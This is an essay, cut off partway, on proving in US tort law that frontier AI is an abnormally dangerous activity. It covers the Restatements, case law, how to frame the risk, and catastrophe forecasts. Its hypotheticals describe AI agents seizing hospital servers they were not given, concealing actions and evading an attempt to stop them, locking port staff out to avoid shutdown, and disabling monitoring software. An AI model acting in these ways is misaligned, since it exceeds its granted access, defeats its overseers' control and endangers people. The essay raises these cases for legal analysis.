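# Proving in court that frontier AI carries a highly significant risk of catastrophe

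## The legal test and who applies it

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities is a rule of American tort law, which lets injured people sue whoever injured them. In most tort claims, the injured person has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability removes that requirement. A contractor who blasts rock with dynamite is liable for injuries from the rubble, however carefully the crew laid the charges. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for treating the developers of the most capable AI systems in much the same way. Whether courts could do so under existing law depends largely on how much risk those developers create.

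Suppose a company trains and releases a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Its engineers test the model for months, follow industry best practice and bring in outside evaluators, who find no reason to stop the release. Six months later, a customer asks an agent running on the model to cut a firm's computing bills. The agent takes over a hospital network's servers, and the wards lose their monitoring. Thirty patients die, and their families sue.

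On these facts a negligence claim probably fails, because the company did what a careful developer would have done. The families may not be able to use products liability, a separate and partly strict regime, either. State courts have yet to settle whether software is a product, as Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The remaining argument is that training or releasing such a model is abnormally dangerous, which requires the families to prove how risky that activity is. The thirty deaths alone do not show that the risk was high, since very unlikely events sometimes happen.

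### From six factors to two

The rule comes from *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case that the House of Lords decided in 1868. Water from a mill owner's reservoir broke into disused coal workings he didn't know about and flooded a neighbor's mine. The Lords held the mill owner liable even though he had not been careless. American courts were divided over the principle for decades, but close to half the states had adopted some version of it by the 1930s, according to *Strict Liability for Abnormally Dangerous Activity* (Boston, 1999).

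The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, law professors and practicing lawyers, then wrote the principle into its Restatement of Torts, a summary of the common law. The Restatement binds a court only where the court adopts it. The first version (1938) used the term "ultrahazardous". The Second (1977) and Third (2010) use "abnormally dangerous", each with a different test. The test the families face depends on which state's law governs their case.

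Under section 519 of the Second Restatement, anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity is liable for harm to people, land or possessions even after taking "the utmost care", but only for the kind of harm that made the activity abnormally dangerous. Section 520 lists six factors for identifying such activities. In the Third Restatement, section 20(a) imposes liability for physical harm, and section 20(b) reduces the six factors to two requirements.

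| | Second Restatement, § 520 | Third Restatement, § 20(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | (a) "existence of a high degree of risk of some harm" to others | (1) a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" |
| Severity | (b) "likelihood that the harm that results from it will be great" | inside the same phrase |
| Effect of care | (c) whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk | (1) the risk must remain "even when reasonable care is exercised by all actors" |
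| Common use | (d) how far the activity is out of common use | (2) the activity must not be in common use |
| Place | (e) whether the activity suits its location | no separate requirement |
| Value | (f) whether the dangers outweigh the value to the community | not a direct factor |
| How the parts combine | the court weighs all six | the plaintiff needs both |

The first two rows cover the risk element, which is the part of each test about how likely the harm is and how great it would be. Under the third row, only the risk that remains despite careful conduct counts.

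The Second Restatement splits the risk element into two factors. Factor (a) concerns the chance of any harm to others, P(H). Factor (b) concerns the chance that the harm will be great if it occurs, P(G | H). The chance of great harm is the product of the two. For example, if a hypothetical model had a 90 percent chance of injuring somebody in a given year despite all care, and one in 200 of the years with an injury brought a disaster, the yearly chance of disaster would be 0.45 percent. The plaintiff would have a strong factor (a) and a weak factor (b). With a plant that almost never fails but kills thousands when it does, factor (a) would be weak and factor (b) strong.

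In principle a plaintiff can make up for weakness on one factor with strength on another. The drafters wrote in an official comment that the essential question is whether the risk is unusual enough, "either because of its magnitude or because of the circumstances surrounding it", to justify strict liability. Simons, in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability* (2009), calls that multifactor test "spongy and indeterminate" and welcomes its replacement. Working from a 2005 draft of the Third Restatement, Simons says the most significant changes to the definition of abnormal danger are the move to two requirements and the explicit rejection of value to the community as a factor.

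Both changes push a dispute about frontier AI toward the risk element. Under the Second Restatement, a developer can answer evidence of danger with evidence of medical discoveries and economic growth, but such evidence has no direct place in the Third's test. A plaintiff who fails to prove the risk, however, now loses even if the activity is unusual or badly located. The parties can still dispute whether the activity is in common use, but the plaintiff starts in a fair position because only a handful of companies train frontier models.

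The families should find "foreseeable" easier to prove than "highly significant". In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) observe that AI companies acknowledge the possibility of serious misuse and that many experts warn of it, which tends to make such misuse foreseeable. They are writing about negligence, but the point applies here too. Neither the section nor the older test attaches a number to "highly significant".

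A developer can also use the words "by all actors" to argue that the Third Restatement's test excludes the risk of deliberate misuse, because a terrorist who uses a model to build a pathogen is not taking reasonable care. The test would then cover only the risk that remains when everyone takes reasonable care. The hospital families avoid this difficulty because the customer in their case gave an innocent instruction.

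### Judge and jury

A judge normally decides whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. The Oregon Supreme Court took that view in *Loe v. Lenhardt* (1961), on aerial crop spraying, in *McLane v. Northwest Natural Gas* (1970), on natural gas storage, and in *Koos v. Roth* (1982), where a fire that a farmer had set to burn off a field spread to a neighbor's land. The Second Restatement also leaves the question to the judge. It reasons that a jury in a negligence case judges one defendant's conduct on one occasion, while a finding of abnormal danger sets the terms on which a whole enterprise may operate, and that a jury should not decide this for an industry on which a community might depend.

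Under *Koos*, if the classification depends on specific facts that the parties dispute, a jury may find those facts before the judge classifies the activity. In the hospital case, these might include how often the model had evaded its monitors in testing, or whether the developer's safeguards were running that night.

It is less clear whether a judge or a jury should decide the probability of an AI catastrophe. That probability would be the same in a lawsuit against another developer, so it is not specific to these parties. Lawyers call a general fact that a court relies on in shaping a rule a "legislative fact", and judges have more freedom to look outside the trial record to find such facts. A developer could reasonably ask for the judge to decide the question on that ground. The plaintiff might not object, since a judge who has to write an opinion must at least explain why the risk is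 or is not highly significant.

That freedom tends to work against plaintiffs. Boston read roughly a hundred decisions from the preceding thirty-five years and found that claims of abnormal danger rarely succeed. They usually fail early, either on a motion to dismiss, where the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they amount to a legal claim, or on summary judgment, where the judge asks whether anything is left to try. The usual ground is factor (c). Judges conclude that reasonable care would have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and they do so, in Boston's words, "usually without any reliance on record evidence". Many of them also make the test harder for plaintiffs by reading the Second Restatement's word "eliminate" as "reduce".

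How a court describes the activity can settle the matter before the court hears any evidence. Boston gives the example of storing gasoline, where a leaking underground tank is unsafe however careful the owner is, but sound tanks can be quite safe if managed with care. Most courts choose the second description, the storage of petroleum in sound tanks. An AI developer will want to describe its activity as "releasing general-purpose software", most of which hurts nobody, while the families will want to describe it as "releasing an agent that can break into computer systems and that nobody can reliably control".

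The survey dates from 1999 and concerns the Second Restatement, so it isn't evidence of how judges treat the newer test. But the Third Restatement still includes the point about care in its main requirement, and there is no obvious reason for judges to approach it differently. A plaintiff would do better to argue that the activities in the survey, such as fuel storage, had settled methods of control. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), in a suit by nonprofit groups against five AI developers, alleges that no reliable method exists for controlling frontier systems. A plaintiff who could prove that allegation would have most of what factor (c) requires.

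Such a plaintiff would have to be careful about what else to allege. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a 2025 suit over a teenager's suicide, the family alleges that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. That allegation greatly helps a negligence claim, but it also suggests that a few more months would have made a difference, which is the argument a developer needs against a claim of abnormal danger. American procedure lets plaintiffs plead both theories, but the evidence for one tends to weaken the other.

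### Proving a probability

The plaintiff must prove the claim by a preponderance of the evidence, the civil standard, under which a court finds a fact if it is more likely true than not. In an abnormal-danger claim, the fact at issue is itself a probability, which is easy to confuse with the probability that the standard of proof requires.

A hypothetical in *Strict Liability*, a Lewis & Clark Law School teaching handout, illustrates the difference between the standard of proof and the level of risk. A farmer burns off dry straw and takes every reasonable precaution, but the fire escapes and harms a neighbor. Fires of this sort escape about 10 percent of the time despite such precautions, and when they do, the damage is likely to be substantial. The neighbor has to show that the escape rate is, more likely than not, about 10 percent, but not that the fire was more likely than not to escape.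 The judge then decides whether a 10 percent chance of substantial damage is a highly significant risk.

Let p be the probability of some stated harm when everyone takes reasonable care, and let t be the lowest probability of that harm that the court would call highly significant. The plaintiff succeeds on the risk element if the evidence makes it more likely than not that p is at least t. If t were 1 percent for an AI catastrophe of a given size, a judge who put the chance of that catastrophe at 5 percent could find for the plaintiff. A developer's lawyer therefore can't defeat the risk element just by pointing out that the plaintiff's own expert thinks the catastrophe probably won't happen.

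Witnesses can give evidence about p but not about t, which is a legal judgment about how much danger an enterprise may impose on strangers before it must pay for all the resulting harm. Some Oregon judges have accepted a slight likelihood of harm where the possible harm was grave, which suggests that t falls as the possible harm becomes more severe.

The 10 percent in the farmer's case is simply assumed. In a real field-burning case, an expert could estimate the risk by counting past fires, but no expert can do the same for AI catastrophes. It is also unclear how strictly the preponderance standard binds a judge who is finding a general fact about the world to reach a legal classification. A cautious plaintiff would assume that it applies in full.

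### Where the scholars come out

Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the best-known case for bringing frontier AI under the rule. People sometimes cite Weil for the opposite view. When a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum claimed that even Weil thought frontier AI very unlikely to meet the legal definition, Weil replied by quoting the paper.

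Weil argues that training a frontier model is clearly not in common use, because it takes such enormous computing resources. The Third Restatement's other requirement is that the activity pose a "highly significant" risk even when reasonable care is taken. Weil thinks the evidence supports the conclusion that reasonable care may not bring the risk of catastrophic misuse or misalignment (a system pursuing ends its developers did not intend) below that level. In Weil's view, a court persuaded that these systems pose a significant risk of human extinction should therefore class them as abnormally dangerous. But Weil concedes that this is "not the likely outcome of a mechanical application of existing doctrine", because no court would consider it a small step to put a software project in the same class as blasting.

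The first half of that position falls short of the standard of proof, because Weil claims only that care *may* be insufficient, and a plaintiff needs a finding that it probably is.

Van der Merwe and colleagues are more doubtful. They allow that frontier AI "could conceivably qualify" as an abnormally dangerous activity, since few firms develop it and the risks might become unusually large, for instance if systems could carry out cyberattacks on their own. But they note that courts are reluctant to add to the list of such activities, and seldom hold a manufacturer strictly liable on this ground for a dangerous object that is no longer in its possession.

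Writing alone two years later, Ramakrishnan goes further, concluding that negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Ramakrishnan repeats the argument about sellers, now with legal authority to support it. Courts have mostly reserved this kind of strict liability for those who use dangerous things, and the Third Restatement's comments attribute the danger of guns to their improper use, not their sale. Ramakrishnan adds that dangerous capabilities will soon spread to many more developers, which will make it harder to call the activity uncommon.

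A plaintiff who proves a highly significant risk could still lose, because neither of these objections is about the size of the risk. Ramakrishnan takes the possibility of biological catastrophe seriously and could accept Weil's estimate of it while still rejecting the claim.

The objection about sellers looks weaker for some AI systems than for guns. A gun leaves the shop when it is sold, but a model that customers use over the internet stays on machines the developer controls, where the developer can watch it and switch it off. The hospital families could therefore argue that the company was carrying on the activity when their relatives died. The objection has more force against a developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, for anyone to download. It has no force if a model escapes from the developer's premises before any release.

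The developer may have the stronger argument on common use in the long run. A comment in the Third Restatement treats the supply of electricity and gas as common, even though a single company may provide it, because the wires and pipes reach nearly every home. A developer whose model is on most people's phones will want to argue that the same reasoning applies to its model.

Ramakrishnan's deeper objection is about policy. Frontier models produce large benefits that their developers aren't paid for, so making developers pay for all the harm would discourage useful releases as well as dangerous ones. A judge applying the Second Restatement can weigh this argument under factor (f). The Third Restatement has no such factor, though the argument could still make a judge applying it more reluctant to extend the category.

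A narrower rule would cover only abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line, because running an autonomous attack on critical infrastructure, finding flaws in sophisticated code and finding flaws in simple code differ mainly in how much risk they carry. Courts already weigh degrees of risk against reasons for release under negligence law. The difficulty is real, but it also arises with blasting and fireworks, which courts have managed to classify.

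Simons may offer the best explanation of why Weil finds the rule's logic favorable but its likely application unfavorable. The Third Restatement's drafters gave several reasons for strict liability, including that it is fair to hold people liable when they impose a risk on others who impose no similar risk on them. Simons argues that these reasons would justify strict liability well beyond the activities the drafters covered. The fairness reason, at least, fits frontier AI rather well. But a trial judge, bound by the narrower rule and by decisions like those in Boston's survey, would not necessarily act on it.

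### No ruling found as of December 2026

As of December 5, 2026, there is no known ruling on an abnormally dangerous activity claim against an AI developer, though one may exist because many trial-court orders go unreported. The closest decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a federal court in Florida allowed some of a mother's claims over her son's suicide after his conversations with a chatbot to proceed. The strict liability claim that the National Law Review lists in the case was brought under product liability law, which requires proof that the product was defective, not that the whole activity is abnormally dangerous. The parties settled in January 2026.

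More suits are pending. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight that state attorneys general announced on October 14, many of whose allegations resemble earlier ones against Meta. The suit closest in subject to the hospital case is the nonprofits' complaint, filed in San Francisco on November 12 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The nonprofits explicitly allege catastrophic risk, but they sue under California's Unfair Competition Law and, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), also argue public nuisance. They want an order halting development, whereas section 519 offers only compensation for harm already done. A judge could rule for or against the nonprofits without classifying frontier AI under either Restatement.

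## Choosing which risk to prove

A plaintiff who asks a judge to classify frontier AI has to describe its danger precisely enough for somebody to estimate its probability. "AI is dangerous" is too vague. The plaintiff could instead claim that releasing a model creates a 1 percent chance, over its two years in service, of an accident that kills more than 50 people. Experts may disagree about the number, but the claim specifies an activity, a harm and a period. The plaintiff's lawyers choose all three before they call an expert, and their choices can change the estimate by a factor of a thousand even if everyone's views about AI stay the same.

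### The activity

Release is the obvious activity to choose. Most of the ways a model can hurt strangers depend on customers using it, so release carries the highest probability of harm and gives an expert the most incidents to study. Choosing release also lets the developer raise its best objections, which are that courts reserve this liability for people who use dangerous things and that someone else caused the harm.

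Choosing training or internal use avoids both objections, because only the developer has the model at that stage. But this leaves fewer routes to harm, such as theft of the weights or an escape through the company's own network, and most of the evidence about them is in the company's files. California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risk from internal use and send the state regular summaries. Those summaries are exempt from public records requests, according to the online archive copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), so a plaintiff would probably have to get them from the developer during the lawsuit.

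Several companies often contribute to one AI system. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, podcast host Daniel Filan raised a case in which one company trains a model, another adapts it and another sells the result. Weil replied that a court would have to decide which of them had engaged in an abnormally dangerous activity, and that the others would be liable only for negligence. A plaintiff who defines the activity as training a frontier model may therefore lose the strict liability claim against the seller.

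A plaintiff can also try to prove the risk of a much narrower activity. *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) applies the Second Restatement's six factors to a single tool. Health providers use it to pick patients for extra care, and it favored White patients over Black ones. Henson expressly declines to argue for strict liability for all AI harms. Because the activity is so narrow, an expert can count the patients whom the tool passed over. But a patient-selection tool can't plausibly threaten mass death, and a widely used one may fail the common-use test.

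The plaintiff must also decide whether to prove the risk from one model or from the whole industry. Many forecasts of catastrophe concern AI in general, but a plaintiff suing one developer needs to prove the risk from what that developer does. The field-burning example in the Lewis & Clark Law School handout shows why a judge should not accept the industry figure instead. If twenty farmers independently light fires that each have a 10 percent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 88 percent, but each farmer has created only a 10 percent risk.

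Simons points out that strict liability attaches to activities, not isolated acts, so an estimate of the risk from a typical frontier release should be enough. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the defendant's model was worse than its rivals. Evidence about the defendant's own model, such as its record in safety tests, may still be easier to find and harder to dismiss.

### The size of the harm

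Human extinction is the gravest harm a plaintiff could try to prove, and the least probable. Every extinction is also a mass death, and nearly every mass death is also a large loss, so the probability can only rise as the plaintiff tries to prove a less severe harm. The evidence also improves, since accidents and near misses bear more directly on a disaster that kills 100 people than on one that kills everybody. But a court would probably also require a higher probability before calling the risk highly significant, because a 1 percent chance of extinction is more alarming than a 1 percent chance of a billion-dollar loss.

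Extinction would also leave nobody to bring a suit, so any plaintiff will be complaining of a smaller harm. The plaintiff needs to prove the larger risk only to show what kind of activity the developer was engaged in.

Legislators have already drafted intermediate definitions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would declare developing, training and releasing frontier models abnormally dangerous. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its final version uses nearly the same definition as California's, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

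| | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Future of Life Institute model bill |
|---|---|---|
| People | death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 | 100 or more deaths, or substantial injury or illness to 500 or more |
| Property | more than $1 billion | more than $1 billion |
| Counted over | a single incident | for people, one event or any 12 months; for property, any 12 months |
| Also required | the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evaded control | nothing further |
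| Alternative trigger | none | significant disruption of critical infrastructure |

These numbers are political compromises. A California Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 gives the threshold as more than 100 people, and the Assembly's analysis of the September 2025 text gives it as 50. New York's threshold also fell from 100 to 50. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists it as 100 deaths, before the amendment of March 2026. If a life is worth about $10 million, the figure that Filan recalls US regulators using, then 100 deaths and $1 billion are equal losses. By that measure, the final statutes set a lower bar for harm to people than for harm to property.

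The same harm can qualify under one definition but not the other. The thirty deaths in the hospital case would meet SB 53's number if another 21 patients had suffered serious injuries. The deaths fall far short of the model bill's threshold of 100, so under that bill the families would have to argue that the network was critical infrastructure. If a hundred people died separately over a year after following an AI model's medical advice, their deaths would count under the model bill but not under SB 53, which requires a single incident.

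The families could not get compensation under any of these texts today. California's statute carries civil penalties, New York's expressly gives private people no right to sue, and a model bill binds nobody until a state enacts it. The texts are mainly useful to a plaintiff because they define an event that an expert can be asked about. "More than 50 people killed or seriously injured in one incident" is probably a better choice than extinction, because it is grave enough for a low probability to matter and a legislature has already treated it as a catastrophe.

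### The period

Neither Restatement specifies the period over which to measure the risk. A developer will want to talk about a year and a plaintiff about a century. If the risk is the same every year, a yearly probability a and a probability P over n years are related by

P = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ, and a = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

A risk of 1 percent a year comes to about 9.6 percent over ten years. The total is less than 10 percent because P is the chance of at least one disaster, and adding the yearly risks would count outcomes with disasters in several years more than once. A 10 percent risk over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 is about 0.14 percent a year.

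Suppose an expert testifies to that 10 percent figure for the whole industry. The developer's lawyer converts it to 0.14 percent a year and divides it equally among five leading companies, which gives each company a yearly risk of one in 3,500. If each company releases four models a year, the risk from each release is about one in 14,000. The expert hasn't conceded anything, but one in 14,000 sounds very different to a judge than 10 percent.

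The plaintiff's best reply is that the risk may not be spread evenly over time or among companies. If an expert puts half of that 10 percent in the first ten years, the yearly risk during the decade in which the defendant released its model is about 0.5 percent, more than three times the figure for an even spread. The plaintiff's lawyers should therefore ask their expert when the risk is highest as well as how large it is overall. The company with the most capable model could also account for much more than a fifth of the risk.

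The service life of the model that caused the harm seems a sensible period, because it covers what the defendant chose to do. Whichever period the judge picks, the threshold has to cover the same period as the risk estimate. If 1 percent over a decade is highly significant, the matching yearly figure is about 0.1 percent, so a developer can't win just by converting the plaintiff's figure to a yearly one.

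### The kind of harm

Section 519(2) of the Second Restatement limits strict liability to "the kind of harm, the possibility of which makes the activity abnormally dangerous". The Third Restatement reaches a similar result through its general rule on the scope of liability. A plaintiff who proves an enormous risk can therefore still lose if the injury was of a different kind.

Mink farmers lost this way at the Supreme Court of Oregon in *Gronn et ux v. Rogers Construction, Inc* (1960). A road contractor was blasting at a quarry about a third of a mile from their ranch. The noise and vibration frightened the mink during the breeding season, and many kits were stillborn or stunted. Oregon already treated blasting as an ultrahazardous activity, and the court had earlier held a blaster liable when vibration damaged a house. But the judges reasoned that blasting is dangerous because of the physical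 force of an explosion, "not because of the 'psychological' effect" on people or animals. They relied on a similar case in Utah, where frightened mink had killed their own young.

The Second Restatement illustrates the limit with a tame bear, in a comment that Simons quotes. The bear's owner is strictly liable if it mauls someone. But if the bear escapes and falls asleep on a dark road, a careful motorist who drives into it must prove negligence, because a sleeping bear is no more dangerous to a driver than a fallen tree. In each of these examples, strict liability applies only if the harm comes from the feature that made the activity dangerous. It would not cover someone who crashes a car on hearing a false rumor that an AI system has escaped, for much the same reason that it did not cover the mink.

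Under the Supreme Court of Oregon's reasoning in *Koos v. Roth* (1982), a plaintiff with a small injury may rely on the risk of a huge one, provided that both are the same kind of harm. The farmer had plowed a protective strip around the field and brought water tanks, but a whirlwind probably carried burning straw next door, where the damage came to $8,017. The court explained that if a mishap could be lethal or highly destructive, a slight likelihood of that outcome is enough "even if the harm in the actual occurrence is less severe". It added, citing *Gronn*, that the harm must still be of the kind that made the activity dangerous.

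Much then depends on how broadly a judge describes the kind of harm. "Harm from AI" would cover nearly everything, while "human extinction" is so narrow that no plaintiff's injury could fit it. The Oregon judges chose a description between these extremes, the physical force of explosives. For AI, the nearest equivalent is probably the route by which a model does damage. SB 53 lists three such routes, and each can be used to test whether evidence about extinction would help.

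**A cyberattack on a hospital.** The thirty families could prove that autonomous agents are liable to break into computer systems on which lives depend, which matches their injury exactly. Proof that AI might cause extinction through an engineered virus would do little for them, since their relatives did not die of anything like that. It is less clear whether proof that AI might cause extinction through loss of control would help. To finish a task, the agent seized computers that nobody had given it, and people who fear extinction from AI worry about much larger seizures of the same sort. The developer will answer that this was a blunder by a cost-cutting tool that staff could have switched off. A judge could accept either argument, so the families would be unwise to rely on the risk of extinction.

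**A pathogen made with a model's help.** If a man uses a model to modify a virus and the outbreak kills 200 people, the kind of harm plainly matches the risk of a pandemic, and under *Koos* it doesn't matter that the outbreak stayed small. Evidence about extinction adds little, because a pandemic that kills a million people is already grave enough and is more likely than extinction. If the plaintiff uses an extinction forecast, only the part that comes from pathogens counts. For example, if an expert puts the risk of extinction at 5 percent and attributes a tenth of that to engineered diseases, the relevant figure is 0.5 percent.

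The plaintiff's main difficulty is that a third party made the virus. Section 522 of the Second Restatement preserves strict liability when a third party's innocent, negligent or reckless conduct causes the harm, but takes no position on intentional acts, according to vLex's *Section 16.26 Restatement (Second) of Torts § 522* (2016). The Supreme Court of Alaska's *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co* (1978) supports the plaintiff. Four thieves blew up a magazine holding about 80,000 pounds of explosives, apparently to hide an earlier theft, and damaged buildings within two miles and some farther away. The court still imposed liability on the companies responsible for the magazine. An explosion was the danger that storing explosives created, and thieves had broken in at least six times before.

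A developer would point out that the Alaskan thieves only had to set off a finished explosive, whereas someone who gets information from a model still has to build the weapon. The court also relied on more than a century of decisions about explosives, and AI has no such history. If the user could have found the same instructions in a library, the developer can deny that the model made any difference. SB 53 excludes information that is already public in substantially similar form, and a judge might adopt a similar rule.

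**A system that acts against its operators.** Suppose a port runs its cranes with an AI agent. Staff try to shut it down, but it locks them out to finish unloading, and a swinging container kills a dockworker and a passer-by. Evidence about extinction helps most in this kind of case, because much of the fear of extinction concerns systems that people can't switch off. The deaths are a small example of that danger, and small examples count under *Koos*. The developer would reply that the agent was malfunctioning and had no aim of its own, so the plaintiff would need evidence of how it came to resist the shutdown.

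The port company might have no strict liability claim. Under section 24(a) of the Third Restatement, as Simons explains, strict liability doesn't protect people who come into contact with the dangerous activity to benefit from it. An airline passenger must prove negligence, even in states where someone on the ground can recover without doing so. The port resembles the passenger because it chose to use the agent, while the passer-by resembles the person on the ground. The dockworker falls somewhere in between, and the developer would compare that worker to a groomer, who can't bring a strict liability claim over a dangerous dog accepted for pay.

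### Hindsight and the accident itself

A judge considers the risk after an accident has happened, but the common law test is what the activity could have done. That is why the farmer's $8,017 fire could count as potentially lethal. Judging the risk purely by hindsight would make the question pointless, because the accident that occurred would count as certain and a worse one as impossible. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of its model bill, comes close to an outcome test. It describes frontier development as ultra-hazardous "but only when a frontier AI model causes catastrophic harm".

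Weil told Filan that the risk should be judged by what the people who trained and deployed the system should have believed when they made those decisions. He was discussing punitive damages for near-catastrophes, but the approach suits classification too. The First Restatement, which Boston reproduces, protected people whom the actor "should recognize as likely to be harmed", and the Third requires a foreseeable risk. But the Second Restatement's factors don't mention foreseeability, and the Oregon judges in *Koos* called the probability of harm "a fact in the natural world". A judge who took that literally might count a danger that nobody could have discovered in time.

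The difference matters when evidence turns up late. Suppose university researchers find, a year after release, that a model disables monitoring software when it is short of time. Their finding helps to show how dangerous the model was at release, but not that the developer should have known. Under the Third Restatement, the plaintiff needs to show both. An internal test with the same result from before the release would help to show both, and also that the developer actually knew of the risk. According to a comment in the Third Restatement, such knowledge strengthens the case for strict liability because the defendant is deliberately running the risk for its own advantage.

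The accident is evidence of how large the risk already was. Suppose a judge initially thinks that models like the defendant's have either a 1 percent or a 10 percent chance per year of causing a hospital disaster, and gives the higher figure a 20 percent chance of being right. If the defendant's model causes such a disaster in its first year, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence) raises that 20 percent to about 71 percent, because the disaster was ten times likelier under the higher figure. That meets the preponderance standard, which requires more than 50 percent, so a case that would have failed before the accident now succeeds.

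But if the plaintiff chose to prove the risk from frontier models in general, the models that caused no disaster would count too. If forty comparable models with the same unknown risk ran that year and only one failed, the judge's 20 percent falls to about 6 percent. If the risk were 10 percent, about four should have failed. The developer will want this wider comparison, and the plaintiff will want to argue that the other models were less capable or had less access to important computers. Weil's warning in the Filan interview not to "over-update" on one failure is therefore sensible, though the plaintiff need not ignore the failure.

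An accident's cause determines how much the accident helps prove the risk of a larger catastrophe. If the hospital agent shut down the servers because an employee had mislabeled them as spare, the deaths are almost no evidence about extinction, since people who expect extinction and people who dismiss it would have expected such mistakes equally often. If its logs show that it recognized the servers, concealed what it was doing and worked around an attempt to stop it, the deaths are much better evidence that developers can't control their systems.

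## Reading the forecasts and their disagreements

The probability p can't be calculated from a record of past AI catastrophes, so a plaintiff's figure will usually come from people's guesses. These range from under 0.01 percent to 99.9 percent. Part of that range exists because different kinds of people were asked different questions, which a good witness can explain. The rest reflects real disagreement about where AI is going, which weeks of organized argument have barely reduced.

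### The current figures

The closest thing to current expert opinion is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2025. The institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, as well as members of the public and superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-range questions). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's answers from May 19 to June 10, 2026.

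One of its questions comes close to the harm that SB 53 defines. Panelists gave the probability that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median expert answered 62 percent, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the public 35 percent. Assuming such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both gave a 50 percent chance that it comes by 2035 and a 25 percent chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians gives, very roughly, 31 percent by 2035 and 16 percent by 2031. They most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, which closely matches the hospital families' case.

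A developer would do better to attack the scope of the 62 percent forecast than to call it speculation. The forecast covers every AI system and every operator, careful or not, whereas under the Third Restatement only the risk that remains when everyone takes reasonable care counts. Nearly all published forecasts have this defect. Spread evenly over the years to 2050, 62 percent is also only about 4 percent a year worldwide, and one company's share would be smaller.

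The estimates for mass death are far lower. LEAP respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity (some 800 million people) within five years. The institute used the same threshold in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, so the medians can be compared.

| Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
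| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, assuming slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, assuming rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the institute, reports that 169 people took part from June to October 2022, roughly half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on various risks. They made forecasts, argued over them in teams and competed for prizes for the best written reasons. Because nobody could score forecasts for distant dates such as 2100 in time to award prizes, the organizers rewarded people for predicting what the other forecasters would say about those dates. The best-known results concern human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000. The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent, and the AI experts' was 3 percent.

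Developers' lawyers will want to cite the 0.38 percent, but the forecasters stopped updating on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Superforecasters have since raised their expectations of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, in which panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters therefore no longer expect much less of AI than experts do. However, a technology can have an enormous impact without killing anyone, so these ratings don't show how much superforecasters have changed their estimates of mass death.

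The 2026 rows in the table are harder to use than they look, because each assumes the answer to another question. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. A court needs an overall probability. If r is the chance of rapid progress and everything else counts as slow (LEAP also has a moderate scenario, which this ignores), the probability of the catastrophe by 2100 is

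P = r × 10% + (1 − r) × 2%.

With r at 20 percent, P is 3.6 percent. With r at 60 percent, it is 6.8 percent.

The institute's first attempt to measure r went wrong. Its 2025 questionnaire asked what percentage of panelists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best description of progress, but its report presented the answers as the probability of each scenario. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* distinguishes the expected share of votes from the probability. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to vote "rapid". The institute revised its report after the criticism, according to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. *A major flaw* (2025) argues that even the survey's slow scenario described something close to human-level AI, so a determined sceptic would not accept the slow-progress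 figure as a minimum. A plaintiff's expert who relies on the rapid-progress row will have to supply a value for r and defend it.

### Whom the researchers asked

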